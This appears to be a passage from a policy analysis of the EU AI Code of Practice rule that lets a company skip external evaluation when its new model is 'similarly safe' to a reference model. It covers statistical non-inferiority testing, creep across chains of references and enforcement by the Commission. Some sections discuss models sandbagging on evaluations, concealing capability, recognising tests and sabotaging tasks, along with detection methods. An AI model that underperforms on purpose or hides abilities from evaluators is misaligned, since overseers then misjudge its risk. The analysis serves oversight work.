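Under the Code, the answer is yes, because the two routes to reference status are joined by "or". METR interprets the date the same way in its example framework. Some of the models available under this rule were highly capable at the time. In July 2025, CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the systemic-risk category. Such a model can serve as a reference even though its developer has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

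The drafters probably needed a rule like this to make the exception work from the start, because no model had completed the assessment the Code describes when they published it. A reader who interprets the exception by its purpose can't ignore the rule, but can still apply the other conditions strictly. According to METR, the developer of Claude Opus 4 had decided as a precaution that the model might have reached its threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards. A new model that matched Opus 4 in biology but had weaker safeguards should fail the comparison.

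A company might try to extend the rule to newer versions by arguing that they inherit the date their model first came onto the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a version released in 2026 could belong to a model that first came onto the market in June 2025, if both came from the same pre-training run. Evaluators have the better argument, because under the glossary a comparison concerns a single version, and the 2026 version was not on the market before July 2025.

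The old-model rule matters less as models improve, because a new frontier model will usually score far above anything from early 2025 and fail the comparison. The rule now mainly helps companies that release cheap or specialised models.

### Whether a rival's model can be a reference

Appendix 2 doesn't require a company's reference model to be one of its own. Measure 10.2 also covers the case where all of a company's models are similarly safe, which makes most sense if the company can use a reference model that it doesn't offer itself.

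Few models from rival companies will qualify. The Code assumes sufficient visibility only if the company has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A company could try to prove this visibility another way, but a customer who can only send questions to a closed model doesn't know its architecture or how its safeguards work. A business partner that has the parameters and the internal documentation might know enough.

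Open-weight models are easier to study, but a full assessment may require information about training as well as the parameters. A company can rely on an open-weight model released after 10 July 2025 only if the model has also gone through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A developer that hasn't signed the Code is unlikely to have sent one, so the open-weight models that qualify are mostly older. A company that relies on one should allow a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

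### Whether an exempted model can become a reference

Suppose a company compares model B with reference model A, claims the exception and skips external evaluation. A year later it wants to use B as the reference for model C. B qualifies only if it has gone through the full risk assessment.

The company could argue that it has. Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment before any model goes on the market, with no exception for similarly safe models, so B must have completed whatever the Code required of it. But the last paragraph of Appendix 2.2 suggests otherwise. If A loses its status and the company finds no replacement, the company must complete the parts of the full assessment from which B was exempt. This requirement would make little sense if B had already completed the full assessment. The stricter reading also fits the Code's purpose better, because it bases every exemption on a model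 that was assessed in full or was already on the market when the Code appeared.

B can still become a reference if the company later completes the missing parts, including external evaluation. Applying the rule to each risk separately also seems sensible. In the three-model example, Medium went through external evaluation for manipulation, so it could serve as a reference for a later chatbot on that risk but not on cyber offence.

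Even on the stricter reading, a company could formally exempt a line of models without any outside test. If A was released in June 2025 and no outsider ever tested it, the company can compare B, C and D directly with A and exempt all three. The stricter reading does limit how dangerous these models can become, because none may pose a materially higher risk than A. If B could serve as the reference for C, and C for D, the minor increases in risk allowed at each step could add up without anyone comparing D with A.

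A newer model can also become a reference if its company fails to find pre-market evaluators, as long as the model completes the full assessment. The reference may be a frontier model, and weaker models can then rely on it. Outsiders would still have the chance to test the reference after release, though the model might keep its reference status if nobody applied.

Developers already tend to compare each model with the one before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* compares its model with 3.5 Flash, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* with 3.6 Flash, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* with 3.7 Flash. The last two describe the newer model as performing similarly to its predecessor across safety and tone, even though 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than 3.6 Flash on one automated text safety test. These comparisons concern content safety and are not claims under the Code, but a company that used the same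 format to justify the exception would also have to compare its new model with the original reference model.

### Two other kinds of equivalence

A company might also try to avoid the access duty by claiming that its own methods are as good as external testing. A recital of the Code recognises providers that demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" more efficiently. The recital concerns methods, whereas Appendix 2 compares models. A company could use it to argue that a faster automated test should count as state-of-the-art, but not to replace external evaluators with its own staff, because Measure 3.5 contains only one exception and the recital doesn't add another. An internal team also can't produce the same outcome, because part of what external evaluators provide is a result independent of the company.

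The AI Act's "alternative adequate means", which are for providers that don't follow a code of practice, are also different from this exception. According to the European Commission, xAI has to use them for the Act's transparency and copyright duties because it signed only the code's safety chapter. For safety, xAI has accepted Measure 3.5, so it needs the exception in Appendix 2 to withhold access.

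A signatory that refused access without meeting the conditions in Appendix 2 could still try to show that its own testing satisfied Article 55 of the Act. Much like a non-signatory, it could not rely on the Code on that issue. Interface expects providers that use alternative means of compliance to face greater regulatory scrutiny.

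## How to test a claim that a model is similarly safe

To claim the exception, a company has to show that its new model scores no higher than the safe reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code doesn't put a number on "negligible" or prescribe a statistical test. Drug regulators have a standard method for a similar problem, which is showing that a new medicine is not much worse than an old one. By that method, a few hundred questions are often too few to support the claim about an AI model. The method also doesn't ensure that the comparison measures the right thing, however precise it is.

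### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a company gives two models 20 hacking tasks each. The reference model solves 12 and the new model solves 17. The new model's success rate is 25 percentage points higher, but with so few tasks a standard significance test can't rule out luck. The company could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", and running fewer tasks would make that result easier to get. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalence and with a test too small to find a difference.

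Developers often make this kind of claim without the evidence for it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, which takes up less memory, performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none released question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim. Singh says readers can't check the claims, but doesn't call any of them false. The claims concern compression rather than danger, but a Model Report that called a model "comparable to its predecessor" on the same evidence would have the same weakness.

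### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. In drug trials, it assumes that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a fixed margin, and the company has to disprove this. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the method. For a dangerous capability, a higher score is worse, so the new model passes if the upper confidence limit of (new score − reference score) is below a margin that the company fixed beforehand.

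Suppose both models answer 400 independent questions and both score 60%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 3.5 percentage points. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, the upper limit is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 5.7 points here. With a margin of 3 points, the new model fails the test even though the scores are identical, because the data are compatible with it being 5 points better. In the earlier example of 58 and 60 solved tasks out of 100, the upper limit would be 9.4 points.

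The company can calculate beforehand how many questions it needs. If the models are equally good and it wants an 80% chance of passing, the number per model is (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03², or about 3,300. The number changes greatly with the true difference between the models:

| True ability of the new model | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|
| 1 point better than the reference | 7,400 |
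| Equal | 3,300 |
| 2 points weaker | 1,200 |
| 10 points weaker | 180 |

The test therefore needs far fewer questions when a model is clearly weaker than its reference, which is also where the exception makes most sense, than when the two are nearly equal. Even 3,300 short questions take little computing, though a company might object that the Code asks only for "light-weight" benchmarks. At 2,000 tokens each and an assumed $10 per million tokens, they would cost $66 per model. Long hacking tasks cost far more to run, and writing thousands of independent ones is even harder.

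A stricter error rate may be appropriate, because wrongly passing a model removes the evaluators who might have discovered the mistake. Failing a model is less serious, since it doesn't prove the model is dangerous and only requires the company to give evaluators access as usual. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a one-sided error of 2.5%. Using that rate here would raise the number of questions from 3,300 to about 4,200.

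The scores must also be no higher on *all* the relevant benchmarks. If an equally capable model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks, its chance of passing them all is 11%. To raise that to 80%, the company would need about 7,100 questions per benchmark. The company should fix the list of benchmarks and the margin before testing, because it may be tempted to drop a benchmark that went badly.

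### How to choose the margin

Drug regulators base the margin on the known benefit of the old treatment. When the FDA assessed reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, earlier trials indicated that the older drug streptokinase lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The agency decided that a new drug should preserve at least half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out an increase in the death rate of more than 1.05 percentage points.

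A company could do something similar with its risk tiers. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, and the company has concluded from its own analysis that a model scoring 66% would need stronger safeguards. A 3-point margin would cover half the gap between those scores. A 10-point margin would be indefensible, because a model could pass the test despite being in the next risk tier.

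The hard part is justifying the 66%. METR notes in its example framework that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. The EMA wants drug companies to justify each margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says no rule covers every situation. Similarly, an AI company would have to explain what an attacker could do with three more points. If it can't, it should choose a smaller margin or not claim the exception.

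A wide margin can hide real differences. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to test whether models did equally well in both languages. Twelve models passed, although four showed statistically detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. That is fine for comparing puzzle difficulty, but a 4.8-point difference might matter when testing whether a model helps people attack power grids.

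When the margin is chosen matters as well as its size, because a company that picks it after seeing the scores can nearly always find one wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer a model through its activations, tried a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the result exploratory because nobody had fixed the margin in advance or shown that 7 points was negligible.

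One way around this is to report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in studying what models can report about their own computation. For the exception, that margin is the upper limit. A Model Report could state "at most 5.7 points higher, with 95% confidence", and the AI Office could decide whether 5.7 points is negligible.

### How to manage with fewer questions

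The company needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. The number of questions needed is about 6.18 × the disagreement rate / the margin squared, where the disagreement rate is how often one model succeeds and the other fails.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that holds on many benchmarks. The variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. At a score of 60%, this means a disagreement rate of 24%, which reduces the number of questions needed from 3,300 to about 1,650. Singh found a median disagreement of 12% between compressed models and their originals, which would reduce the number to about 825. Two separate releases will usually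 differ more than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them will usually take more than 825 questions.

Repeated attempts at each question also help. Wang distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from variation in a model's answers across attempts. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, pairing and averaging over many attempts reduced the standard error of a typical comparison from about 6 points to 1 or 2. The upper limit would then be 1.6 to 3.3 points above the observed difference, so even a small benchmark might be enough for a 3-point margin. But repetition can't remove the noise from the choice of questions, so a hundred attempts at each of 40 tasks give less information than 4,000 independent tasks.

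Related questions cause a similar problem. Ten questions about one computer network may provide little more information than one, because a model that misunderstands the network will fail them all. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A company with that problem would need roughly nine times as many questions to get the precision it would have if its questions were independent.

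Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the 400-question example were reported at half its true size, the upper limit would be about 2.8 points and the model would wrongly pass. A regulator should therefore ask for the result on each question and recalculate the limit.

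Singh compared two compressed versions of one model. Their scores on a set of maths problems differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the first version and 8.5% only by the second. Two models with the same hacking score could likewise be good at different attacks, and the new one might have learned the few that do the most damage.

### When the benchmark cannot tell the models apart

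A drug trial can find two drugs similar because neither worked. The FDA therefore wants evidence of "assay sensitivity", meaning that the trial could have detected a difference of a given size. A benchmark used to show that two models are similarly safe needs assay sensitivity too.

Saturation is the most obvious way for a test to lose its ability to detect a difference between models. If the reference model already scores 98%, no model can beat it by more than 2 points, so none can exceed a 3-point margin. A difference of less than 2 points could still be important. A model that completes each step of an attack with 98% reliability finishes a 20-step chain 67% of the time, if the steps are independent. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models score 92 to 100% on the American law school admission test, so that test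 is nearly useless for showing that one of them is no more capable than another.

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that includes the European Union), tells evaluators of frontier models to watch for saturation. The remedy is to use harder tasks, ideally ones on which the reference scores near the middle of the range.

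Leaked questions can also mislead. For the exception, the danger is that the reference model has trained on the test and looks better than it is, whereas evaluators usually worry about this in the model being tested. If the reference model's true ability is 50% but leaked questions raise its score to 60%, a new model that scores 58% without having seen them will appear slightly weaker when it is 8 points stronger. Testing both models on new, private questions would reveal this.

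Careless testing is a further threat because it tends to make models look alike. If a tool crashes in half the tasks, both models fail those tasks and the gap between them shrinks. The FDA warns that sloppiness in a non-inferiority trial favours the conclusion the company wants, whereas in an ordinary trial it makes success less likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients end up taking the other group's drug, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A product that passes some requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, could distort a comparison in the same way.

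Two controls would catch many of these faults. The company can test the reference model twice and check that the results match. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that the same model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The company can also include a third model that it knows to be more capable. If that model doesn't score clearly above the reference, the benchmark can't show that the new model is no more capable than the reference.

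### When a model does worse than it could

Larger samples reduce noise but don't correct a score that is too low for other reasons. For example, the company's engineers may have spent months finding the best prompts and tools for the reference model but only an afternoon on the new model. The new model might then score 58% when a determined attacker could get it to score 70%.

Even the scoring method can have a large effect on results. In a small experiment on one model, Singh kept the model's outputs the same and changed only the software that extracts the final answer from them. The score on a maths benchmark rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, an increase about eleven times the 3-point margin.

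A prompt that suits the reference model may not suit the new one, so giving both models identical prompts isn't enough. According to the international guidance, scoring should always be the same for all models, but each model may need its own prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what it can do. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of engineering time and let the testers use it differently for each model.

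The company should rerun both models with the same tools and the same limits on computing power. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any independent attempt, it will solve about 89% of tasks when given ten attempts. Comparing an old ten-attempt score with a new one-attempt score could therefore make two identical models look 69 points apart. Settings can also affect behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, for example, showed more awareness that it was being tested when it ran at its maximum reasoning setting. The company should repeat the comparison at several levels of computing power, since the new model may be weaker with one attempt but stronger with twenty.

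Deliberate underperformance is the hardest problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, its score fell by about 16 points. A model that held back as much without being told to could be 10 points better than its reference, appear 6 points worse, and easily pass the test. No claim under the Code is known to have involved this, but METR's framework lists "capability concealment" as an example of a risk scenario.

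Outside evaluators could reasonably check the claim with a short test of both models, starting from the lightest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. Instead of repeating the whole comparison, they could concentrate on tasks that the reference model solved and the new model failed. If the two models had equal scores on 825 shared questions but their results differed on 12% of them, there would be about 50 such tasks, few enough for a small team to read every trace in a week. If the new model refused, held back or lost its tools in many of them, its score is too low. Traces without these problems would be weaker evidence that the score is accurate, given how well Astra can hide its sandbagging, so the evaluators should also fine-tune the new model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps.

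### What capability scores leave out

A model that is no more capable than its reference can still be more dangerous if it is more inclined to deceive people or has weaker safeguards. The exception requires companies to consider known differences of this kind, but capability benchmarks won't reveal them. The newer Astra is more capable than its predecessor but falsified data far less often in Apollo's tests. This suggests that the inclination to deceive can fall as ability rises, although Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

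A company can compare the two models' inclinations directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with paired comparisons, a check of the model against itself and equivalence tests. Such comparisons are difficult when the behaviour is rare, as the worst behaviour often is. If the reference model sabotages its task in 0.2% of runs, a 3-point margin is far too wide, because it would allow a rate of 3.2% in the new model. To rule out a doubling, the company would need about 6,200 independent runs of each model. It might do better to look for situations that provoke the behaviour more often and compare the models there.

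Evaluators should test safeguards by attacking them rather than with a questionnaire. The same testers should spend the same number of hours trying to break each model's safeguards, and report how many dangerous requests got through. They should try new attacks on the new model as well as the prompts that worked on the reference model, because the company may have blocked the old prompts and left similar ones open. Appendix 3.3 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, requires this kind of adversarial testing in the full risk assessment, including attempts to remove safeguards by fine-tuning, to the extent that the company's case for accepting the risk depends on those safeguards.

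### How small steps add up

If each model is compared only with the one before, danger can grow even when every test is done honestly and precisely. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark and the company then releases ten versions, each scoring one point higher than the last. Every step is well inside the 3-point margin, but the tenth version scores 70%, a total increase of more than three times that margin.

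When each version is compared only with its predecessor, more precise measurement makes small changes more likely to add up without any version failing the test. With 3,300 shared questions and 12% disagreement between versions, a version that is one point better than its predecessor passes about 95% of the time, and ten such versions in a row all pass about 60% of the time. If the company compared each version with the original reference instead, the third would be 3 points ahead and would pass only 5% of the time.

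Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, on trials of migraine drugs, describes how drug B can pass a comparison with drug A, and drug C can then pass one with drug B, even though each new drug is slightly less effective than the one before. The suggested remedy is to tie the margin to the evidence for the original drug.

The margins in common use may not offer much protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined 174 trials and used simulations to estimate how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the old one. Assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse, they found that 56% of those that passed the median trial were also worse. When they assumed that only half of the treatments entering were worse, the average share among those that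 passed fell to 36%. The tests filtered out some bad treatments, but the result depended heavily on which treatments companies chose to submit. Something similar could happen with AI models if companies mostly claimed the exception for improved versions.

On the stricter reading of Appendix 2, an exempted model can't become the next reference, which would prevent a chain like the one above. The AI Office could check this by asking providers to state the total difference from the original reference in every Model Report. That difference should be measured on current benchmarks, because an old score on an old benchmark is a poor guide to a new model.

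### What happened with medical devices

The United States has long used a rule of this kind for medical devices. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier one, called the predicate, which may itself have been cleared this way. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang, 2023) traced the chain of predicates behind one surgical robot, the Da Vinci Si, and found 50 different devices in 15 product categories, including simple forceps and freezing instruments.

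A chain of predicates can lead far from the original device. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test for identifying where a cancer started, which the FDA cleared in 2008. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a screening kit for illegal drugs. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

Each clearance in the chain may add little evidence. Lefkovich and colleagues cite a study of the chains of predicates behind surgical robots, in which only 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% came with no supporting data. Predicates can also pass on faults to later devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that 4.3% of devices cleared by this route relied on a predicate under an ongoing recall, and that devices with recalled predicates were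 more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that the predicates caused the later recalls, since some types of device are riskier than others.

The case most relevant to AI models is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip that combined features of three earlier devices, each of which seemed safe. Nobody tested the combination in patients before it went on sale, and the manufacturer had to recall it because it shed metal particles. A company could make the same mistake with AI models. Suppose one reference model is very capable but has strong safeguards, and another has weak safeguards but can't do much harm. A new model with the abilities of the first and the safeguards of the second would be dangerous, even though each feature has a precedent. For any one risk, the company should therefore have to compare the whole model with a single reference model.

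Proposals for reform have focused on finding the risky links in a device's chain of predicates. Tracing the whole chain takes a lot of work, so Lefkovich and colleagues suggest looking for points where a device and its predicate have different product codes, which may indicate a new technology or use. For models, a type of tool or input that the reference model never had would be a useful warning sign. The alternative is to require full testing of every product, but the scoping review notes that the stricter American route for devices takes longer, costs more and could hold back innovation.

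The comparison with medical devices fails in several ways, only some of which favour the Code. The FDA decides whether a device is equivalent before it goes on sale, whereas a signatory makes the first decision about its own model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a device can't do. However, a company can run its old and new models on the same thousand tasks in an afternoon, which isn't possible with devices such as artificial hips. The exception also leaves the company's own monitoring and its Model Report in place. Comparison between models could therefore be much more rigorous than it has been for devices, provided somebody insists on seeing the results.

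### A checklist for a Model Report

The AI Office could apply the following checks to any Model Report that relies on the exception. An evaluator could use them too if the company shared the relevant pages. "Required" means the item is clearly an obligation under the Code, and "proposal" means it isn't.

| Check | What the report should contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The name of the reference model, the risk concerned and the reasons why it qualifies | Required |
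| Scenarios | An explanation of why the new model opens no materially different route to harm | Required |
| Benchmarks | Scores for both models on general and risk-specific abilities, none higher for the new model beyond a negligible margin or a minor, immaterial increase | Required |
| Uncertainty | A sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information | Required |
| Numerical margin | A margin for each benchmark, with a dated record showing that the company fixed and justified it before testing | Proposal |
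| Upper limit | The upper confidence limit of the difference, the number of questions and an allowance for related questions | Proposal |
| Sensitivity | A repeat test of the reference, and a more capable third model that the benchmark can tell apart from it | Proposal |
| Effort | Equal engineering time, tools and computing power for both models, with refusals overcome | Probably required in part, through the rules on elicitation |
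| Hidden ability | A short outside test of both models, with traces and helpful-only versions | Proposal |
| Inclinations and safeguards | An account of all known differences that could materially increase the risk | Required |
| Equal attack | Results from the same testers attacking both sets of safeguards for the same time | Proposal |
| Drift | The total difference from the original, fully assessed reference, measured on current benchmarks | Proposal |
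| Raw results | Question-by-question results that the AI Office can use to recalculate the limit | Proposal, though the Office can already request detailed evaluation results |

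## Who can enforce access, in the European Union and the United States

The Code gives evaluators no right to sue a company they suspect of misusing the exception. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it must base any fine on the AI Act itself. It has broad powers to demand information and test models, but no clear power to order a company to let others test them. In the United States, California and New York require large developers to disclose how far they involved outsiders, but neither state's disclosure law requires them to involve any.

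### What a rejected evaluator can do

Suppose a biosecurity laboratory applies for the helpful-only version of a new model, and the company replies that the model is similarly safe to last year's. The laboratory thinks the company's benchmarks were too easy to support that claim. The company made its promise under the Code to demonstrate compliance to the Commission, and the laboratory isn't a party to it. An evaluator with a signed access agreement could sue for breach of contract, but the laboratory has no such agreement because its application was rejected.

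The laboratory could complain to the AI Office, though none of the Office's channels is meant for evaluators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but it covers providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with a provider, which might include an evaluator whose account the company has just slowed down but probably not a rejected applicant. The third channel is for downstream providers, businesses that sell their own products built on somebody else's model, and few evaluators do that. Article 89(2) of the Act gives downstream providers the right to complain, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

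The laboratory can simply write to the Office, or to the scientific panel of 60 independent experts that advises it. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, or ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. This is probably the better route if the laboratory has evidence that the model is dangerous, rather than evidence that the company treated it unfairly. But the articles on the Commission's powers set out what it "may" do, so the laboratory can't count on a response.

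### Whether breaking the promise breaks the AI Act

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a request for corrective measures, or denying the Commission access to a model. Breaking the Code is not a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that a company that refused evaluators also breached the Act, most likely Article 55.

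A company that signed the Code of Practice and then shuts out external evaluators has arguably breached Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from a model's use, so the duty continues after release. The company has told the Commission that it will meet this duty by following the Code. If it refuses access, it has dropped part of that method and needs to show that something else served the same purpose. Article 55 also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, which a company that does all its testing alone will find harder to claim if other leading developers regularly let outsiders test helpful-only versions and read raw traces.

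The company can reasonably reply that Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators after release or reasoning traces, and that recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. If the Commission could fine a signatory merely for breaking Measure 3.5, the signatory would be worse off than Meta, which made no such commitment, and other companies would have a reason not to sign.

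I would expect the outcome to depend on how much the refusal left untested.

If the company turned away one laboratory while five others were testing the model for biological risk, it would hardly be in breach of Article 55. If it admitted no outside evaluators for any risk and monitored the model only by reading user feedback, the Commission could argue that it had stopped assessing the risks, and could cite the refusals as part of the evidence. The company's promise would also make it harder to claim that it didn't know outside testing mattered.

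When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account the commitments that the provider made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether these commitments raise or lower the fine. Keeping them presumably lowers it, and a provider that broke the relevant commitment should at least lose that reduction.

The Commission can punish a company more easily for a false answer than for a refusal, because it doesn't have to prove a breach of Article 55. If it asks how many evaluators applied, and the company replies that none were qualified when it had rejected nine without reading their applications, the Commission can fine the company for giving misleading information.

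### From dialogue to a fine

The European Commission expects to use its formal powers when technical compliance dialogues are not enough. The table shows how the Commission's options apply to the biosecurity laboratory's case.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it could do about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | At any time | Ask the company to reconsider, without compulsion |
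| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Obtain the selection criteria, the list of applicants and the comparison with the reference model |
| Its own evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model and check the company's comparison |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate, with an extra condition for mitigation measures | Require safeguards or restrict the model, but probably not order access for the laboratory |
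| Fine (Article 101) | After preliminary findings and a chance for the company to respond | Punish a breach of the Act or a failure to cooperate |

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request documents that a provider must already have, and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Under the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before information is requested or a model is evaluated.

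Article 93 is the weak point in enforcing access under the EU AI Act. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows the Commission to request compliance measures only for Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, and not for Article 55, which deals with systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the power more broadly, as one to make providers comply with their obligations. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, but that would be an extreme response to a rejected application for access.

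A structured dialogue could still lead to outside access. If a provider offers to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A company might object that testing assesses a risk but doesn't mitigate it. That objection would largely not apply to an offer to give three biosecurity laboratories access for a year and fix the problems they find, since the fixes are clearly mitigation.

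The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access.

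The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct the period starts when the conduct ends. If a company kept evaluators out for two years, those years would therefore not count towards the limit. Each formal request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

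In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health. A refusal to admit evaluators would be unlikely to meet that test without other evidence of danger.

### What access the Commission can demand

The Commission can get much deeper access for itself than Measure 3.5 gives evaluators. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, it can request:

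- access through an API, or internal access, up to and beyond every level that the provider gives its employees;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

The last item seems to allow evaluators to edit a model's reasoning partway through and let it continue, which they need to do when they look for hidden codes in a trace. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission can't demand the weights just because they are on the list.

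The regulation also addresses ways a provider could make access useless in practice. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify the speed and capacity it needs. The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. If necessary, the Commission can have the provider switch off logging, which would keep the Commission's test questions secret. Evaluators under Measure 3.5 have no such right.

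The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, directly from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout. A provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

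These rules cover ties to a provider's rivals, which the Code's definition of independence does not. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, the Commission would have to consider that before appointing Goodfire to test an OpenAI model. But the ties are factors to weigh, and treating them as automatic bars would be a mistake, because a strict ban on recent contracts would exclude all four of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, who are among the people with the most relevant experience.

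The Commission's access doesn't replace that of independent evaluators. The experts it appoints work on a question it has chosen and are bound by professional secrecy, whereas evaluators under Measure 3.5 choose their own questions and can publish the answers. The Commission also needs a reason to evaluate a particular model, while a company's duty to give evaluators access lasts as long as the model is on the market. A company that gave the Commission its weights would still have to give the biosecurity laboratory a proper answer. However, the Commission can also demand access to models from companies that haven't signed the Code and so haven't promised evaluators access.

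### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported a spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

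More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about twenty companies got ones about copyright and training data.

The safety questions bear directly on Measure 3.5. Nemko, a testing and certification company, reports that they covered the access developers offer external evaluators, what developers did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, how they monitor a model's use after release, and protection against theft of the models by people or other AI systems. Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent companies the requests together with guidance on how external evaluation should work. That guidance may matter more than the questions, because a company that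 ignores it will find it harder to argue later that "adequate" access was too vague a standard to follow.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a provider doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined if its answer misleads the Office. Providers of general-purpose models don't have that option, because Article 91 says the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

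The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

### What had followed by December

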